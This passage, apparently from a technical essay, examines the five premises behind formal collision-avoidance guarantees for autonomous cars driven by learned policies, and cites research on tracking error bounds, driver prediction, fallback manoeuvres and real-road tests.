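If all five assumptions are true, the car cannot collide. The software widens the planned trajectory by the tracking error and the other cars' positions by the measurement error, and it approves a plan only if the widened regions never overlap. If the next plan fails this check, the car carries out the fallback, which has already passed it. This argument doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the car would be safe, though slow, even if the policy proposed a reckless lane change every second.

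The guarantee no longer holds if even one of its assumptions is false. In the running example, the lane change that accelerates at 2 m/s² passed the set-based check with 11 m to spare, on the assumption that the driver behind accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and keeps to 130 km/h.

| False premise | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A trailer halves the acceleration that the car achieves | The car ends 11.5 m short of its planned position, and the two may touch |
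| Prediction | The driver behind ignores the speed limit | The car behind may get 12 m further than predicted, and the two may touch |
| Fallback | A third car moves into the same lane | The ego vehicle needs a way back behind the truck and may not have one |
| Sensing | The measured position of the car behind is 1.4 s old | That car is 11.2 m closer than the software assumes, and the two may touch |
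| Timing | The approval arrives 1.4 s late and the car acts on it anyway | The gap has shrunk by 11.2 m, and the two may touch |

Smaller errors add up to the same result. A half-second delay uses 4 m of the margin, a load that cuts the acceleration to 1.5 m/s² uses about 5 m, and a 2 m position error uses the rest.

### Following the plan on real tyres

Several of the studies described simulate the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The model assumes that the wheels roll where they point, but real tyres slip. According to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018), it is valid only while the sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the grip assumed earlier, that limit is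 4 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on a wet one. To stay within it, a lane change along the fifth-degree curve must take at least 2.3 s on the dry road and 3.3 s on the wet one, so the model is not valid for the three-second change on a wet road.

Emergencies are worse. When the third car took the gap, the ego vehicle needed about 3.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration to get back, just under the dry-road limit and nearly twice the wet-road limit. The simulated cars in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* move by this model, so their crash-free runs did not test what happens when tyres slip.

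More detailed models also have limits, and researchers disagree about what they are. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one study that considers a model with simple tyre forces valid up to 0.4 g and another that considers the same model valid only up to 0.2 g. The three-second lane change, at about 0.25 g, is within the first limit but exceeds the second.

A controller can correct for the difference between the kinematic model and the real car. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer* with a full-size car on a closed, paved track. A simulated car moves by the kinematic model, and the real car follows a point one time step (0.1 s) behind it. The controller adds 1.5 m/s² to the planned acceleration for every metre the real car lags and 1 m/s² for every metre per second it is too slow. Over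 1.9 km at up to 11 m/s, the sideways error averaged 2.9 cm and peaked at 18.5 cm. The error along the road averaged 6.8 cm and peaked at 50 cm.

Half a metre is small beside a margin of 11 m, but it is the largest error in one run at urban speed, not a proven limit. The researchers argue that the method also copes with changes in friction and weather, though they tested only one surface. When the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car skips an update, which keeps the measured error small while other traffic keeps moving. Near the end of the accelerating lane change, each pause puts the ego vehicle 3.3 m behind its original schedule, so four pauses would use up the margin. In the test, the virtual car paused only while the real one was setting off.

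A controller also cannot follow a plan that exceeds its limits. In simulations for *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one learned policy still collided in roughly 45 to 85 per cent of training runs after researchers added a PID controller between it and the car, because the controller could not reproduce the policy's abrupt commands.

### Computing a limit on the tracking error

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the error, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, describe how to compute one. Their method uses a simple model for planning and a more realistic one for the car itself. It treats the two as players in a chase. The car tries to stay close to the planned point, while the plan and the disturbances, such as wind, do whatever drives them furthest apart. If $r$ is the car's initial state relative to the plan and $\ell$ is the squared distance between them, the outcome of the chase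 is

$$V(r) = \max_{\text{plan, disturbance}}\ \min_{\text{car}}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(r(t))$$

Here $V(r)$ is the largest squared distance that occurs if both sides play optimally. The states with the smallest value of $V$ form a set that the car never has to leave, and the size of that set is the tracking error bound. The planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound and can then ignore the error. Because the calculation assumes the worst possible plan, the bound applies to any trajectory, including one from a learned policy. The car can use any controller until it reaches the edge of the set, where it must switch to the optimal one.

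In the worked example, a simulated car with five state variables follows a plan that moves at 0.1 units per second. The proven bound on the car's error in following the plan is 0.065 units, and in simulation the error stayed below 0.05. The plan takes about 0.65 s to move 0.065 units, and a car at 25 m/s travels about 16 m in that time. A real car's bound need not scale this way, but if it did, it would exceed the whole margin in the running example.

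The calculation took 23 hours on a grid of about 55 million points, and the researchers say five variables are at the limit of what this method can handle. Adding a sixth, such as sideways slip, on a similar grid would multiply the work by about 30, so the calculation would take roughly a month. They mention faster approximate methods as a way around this limit. The calculation also assumes that obstacles stand still, and the bound holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed range, which a patch of ice would exceed.

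Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, put the limit on the error into the controller. A learned policy chooses a reference speed and a curvature, and model predictive control follows them. The error $e$ should stay inside a band that narrows over time,

$$-\sigma_L\, p(t) < e(t) < \sigma_R\, p(t), \qquad p(t) = (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\iota t} + p_\infty$$

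where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_R$ set the band's width on either side, $p_0$ and $p_\infty$ are its initial and final scale, and $\iota$ sets how fast it narrows. The researchers transform the error so that it grows without limit as it nears the edge of the band, and the controller minimises the transformed error together with the control effort. A safety filter based on a control barrier function then corrects the command.

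The band limits errors in speed and heading, but not in position. A car that stays within 0.5 m/s of its planned speed can be 2.5 m out of place after five seconds, and at 25 m/s a constant heading error of one degree moves it 2.2 m sideways in the same time. The filter can also push the car away from the trajectory the controller was following, and it uses the kinematic model throughout.

In a simulated roundabout, the full system succeeded in 96.25 per cent of runs. A flat policy succeeded in 67.5 per cent, and a learned policy above ordinary model predictive control in 63.75 per cent, so the hierarchy alone did not help. In a system that already had a filter, replacing the ordinary controller with the banded one raised success from 77.5 to 90 per cent. Better tracking therefore helped, but the full system still failed in almost 4 per cent of runs, which a guarantee covering those runs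 would have ruled out.

### Drivers who were missing from the training

The prediction premise can fail because the designer left out something that people ordinarily do. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe such a case in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulator contains three kinds of driver. Level-0 drivers follow a hand-written rule and only hold their speed or brake, so they never change lanes. Level-1 drivers learned through reinforcement learning in traffic made up entirely of level-0 drivers, and level-2 drivers learned the same way in traffic made up of level-1 drivers.

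The level-1 policy had a very low collision rate among the drivers it trained with, but in mixed traffic, where 85 per cent of the drivers could change lanes, it had the highest rate of all the policies. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluation used 10,000 runs of 200 s for each traffic density. Many of the collisions came from two situations that could not have happened in training. In one, the ego vehicle and a car on the far side of the middle lane moved into that lane at the same time. In the other, the ego vehicle pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead pulled out in the same direction. The rate fell considerably when the researchers excluded these cases.

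The collision in the middle lane is the same kind of accident as the one with the third car in the running example. A hierarchy with a formal check would fail in the same way if it assumed that other drivers keep their lanes, because a correct proof would rest on a false prediction. The researchers suggest sending the ego vehicle back to its original lane when it detects either situation, but this works only while there is room behind the truck.

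A policy trained in the mixed traffic had the lowest collision rate among those that could change lanes. Broader training removes the failures that someone has noticed. Yan and colleagues' stress test includes forced lane changes for the same reason, though each neighbouring car attempts at most one per run.

Set-based prediction covers such manoeuvres too, but usually only legal ones. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call their goal legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Drivers commonly break those rules, for example by speeding or drifting across a line without looking.

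### A way back that closes early

While the ego vehicle is in its own lane, its fallback is to stay behind the truck. It loses this option sooner than one might expect. Suppose neither vehicle can brake harder than 6 m/s², and the truck may brake fully at any moment. After $t$ seconds of the accelerating lane change, the ego vehicle can still stop behind the truck only if

$$40 - 5t - t^2 \ \ge\ \frac{(25+2t)^2 - 20^2}{2 \times 6}$$

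The left side is the remaining gap and the right side is the difference between the stopping distances. The condition holds until about 1.4 s, when the car has moved only half a metre sideways. Its side reaches the lane marking at about 1.8 s. If the truck is certain to hold its speed, the car can still return to its original lane until 3.4 s.

After that, the only safe way out is forward into the middle lane, provided no other car can move into it. The third car in the example starts a lane change after one second. At 1.4 s it has drifted 3 cm, much less than drivers normally wander, so no sensor could detect the lane change in time. To satisfy the fallback premise, a check must therefore refuse the overtake at the start whenever a car in the far lane could move into the middle lane. Most such cars stay in their lane, so the ego vehicle would often wait unnecessarily.

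Software can compute a fallback before the car needs it. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving decisions and a separate program verifies them. In parallel, the program computes fail-safe manoeuvres that each end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. *SanDRA* states that such a manoeuvre is always available. This can be true only if the car starts in a state where one exists and the other drivers stay within their predicted movements.

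### Late, wrong and missing measurements

How much a measurement error matters depends on the safety check. If the car behind is measured at 33 m/s but is travelling at 35, set-based prediction loses only 2 m of margin, because the assumed speed limit caps how fast that car can go. The equal-braking criterion, with both cars braking at 8 m/s², would require a gap 8.5 m longer.

The motion of vehicles that the sensors cannot detect is harder to bound. The software can assume, as UN Regulation No. 79 does, that a car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h, just out of range. In five seconds that car covers 181 m and the accelerating ego vehicle covers 149 m, so a clear view of 32 m behind is enough for this check. If the hidden car is travelling at 180 km/h, the clear view must be 101 m.

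The road's grip is the hardest quantity to make an assumption about. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that, with the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, variable conditions make it difficult to guarantee safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. The equal-braking criterion, which required 29 m in the example at 8 m/s², requires 232 m if the designer allows for ice by assuming 1 m/s². The car would have to keep that distance on every road in every season unless it could tell how much grip the road had.

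In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use a single check of each planned trajectory to account for uncertain measurements, disturbances to the car and the future behaviour of other road users. In *Learning-Based State Estimation for Automated Lane-Changing*, Ha, Chakraborty and colleagues instead reconstruct missing information from sensor data while refining the controller, an approach they tested on a scaled vehicle. A better estimate allows smaller margins in the check, but only if there is also a bound on the estimate's error.

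Computing time is the last of the five premises. Pek says verification during driving was not yet ready for automated cars, partly because existing methods were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more. He adds that these methods could not ensure safety for all future time and often offered no alternative when a plan failed. Timing was tight in the car example in *FaSTrack*, where each step lasted 67 ms, while planning took about 66 ms and looking up the control another 2 ms on a desktop computer that is now old.

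A stored fallback makes this premise much easier to satisfy. If a check has approved the next half second of driving and a fallback manoeuvre to follow it, the car carries out that manoeuvre when the next check is late. Slow computing may then make the car miss an overtake, but it doesn't make the car unsafe.

### Learned policies on real roads

Hardly any of the evidence on learned lane changes comes from real traffic. In *A Real-World Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe and Human-Like Tactical Decision-Making*, Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure (2023) present what they believed was the first lane-change policy from deep reinforcement learning to be used on a real road. They trained it in a simple simulator and regularly validated it in a more detailed one, taking the settings for both from real-world data. Their abstract reports better results than other approaches but doesn't give the distance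 driven or the number of lane changes or interventions, which a reader would need to judge safety.

Newer road tests cover other tasks. *MILER* (2026) tested a policy for three laps of a 3 km track in each of two vehicles, one of them on a rainy evening, without human intervention. The policy had to steer around trees, containers and hairpin bends, not merge among other cars. Eighteen kilometres without an intervention is also compatible with a true rate of up to 17 interventions per 100 km.

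*EponaX* (2026) reports a much longer test of a learned policy, covering about 240 km on four routes in Shanghai, including motorway sections, night driving and rain. The safety drivers intervened 64 times. Twelve of these interventions, about 5 per 100 km, had safety-related causes such as wide turns. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3 and 9 per 100 km. Most of the other interventions concerned traffic lights or departures from the route, including choosing the wrong lane. The test did not count lane changes separately, so it gives no failure rate for them.

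In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a car trained on real roads with a human driver as the fallback, who took over whenever necessary. Takeovers jumped at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. After 80,000 steps, the car completed its route without help.

Small road tests can also mislead about improvement. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compared a driving policy before and after reinforcement learning on a full-size car. The trained version got further into a curve in all six pairs of runs, by 10.4 m on average. Chance alone would produce a result this consistent with a one-sided probability of 1 in 64, so an improvement is likely. But a test of the size of the gain was inconclusive, with the gain ranging from −0.50 to +0.57 of the route.

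Formal checks had already been tested on real cars by the time Althoff and Dolan (2014) published *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, which demonstrated them in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. They state that safety holds with respect to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model.

### Monitoring the premises or counting the crashes

Supporters of conditional guarantees point out that software can check the assumptions while the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* combines its proof with a monitor in the car and tests of whether the formal model behaves as expected. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Matthias Althoff says that the safety module works with all standard motion control programs, and that in simulations based on real traffic it prevented accidents without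 making the car drive worse.

Monitoring works well for some premises. If a trailer halves the ego vehicle's acceleration, the car is travelling at 26 m/s after one second instead of 27. It has moved only 0.2 m sideways by then, so it can still abandon the lane change. Monitoring works less well for grip, because a gentle lane change at 0.87 m/s² looks the same whether the tyres could manage 4 m/s² or 8. The true limit becomes apparent when the car attempts the fallback. The third car's drift also becomes visible only after the ego vehicle can no longer return to its original lane. A monitor therefore protects the car only if it detects the false premise while a fallback still works.

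Measured crash rates have the advantage of including every cause, foreseen or not. The drivers in *EponaX* intervened mostly over traffic lights and route choice, which a check on the gaps between vehicles would not have flagged. But comparing a car's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and the comparison has to start again when the software changes.

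Engineers can combine the two approaches by using test drives to measure how often the premises fail, which happens far more often than crashes do. By the same rule of thumb as for collisions, 30,000 km without a failure would put a premise's failure rate below one in 10,000 km. These measurements would still apply after a change to the planner, as long as the change did not affect how other drivers behave. Engineers would then need to know how often a failure leads to a crash, since many failures do not. In the running example, a driver who speeds up to 140 km/h breaks the assumption about the speed limit but still ends up 3 m short of the ego vehicle.
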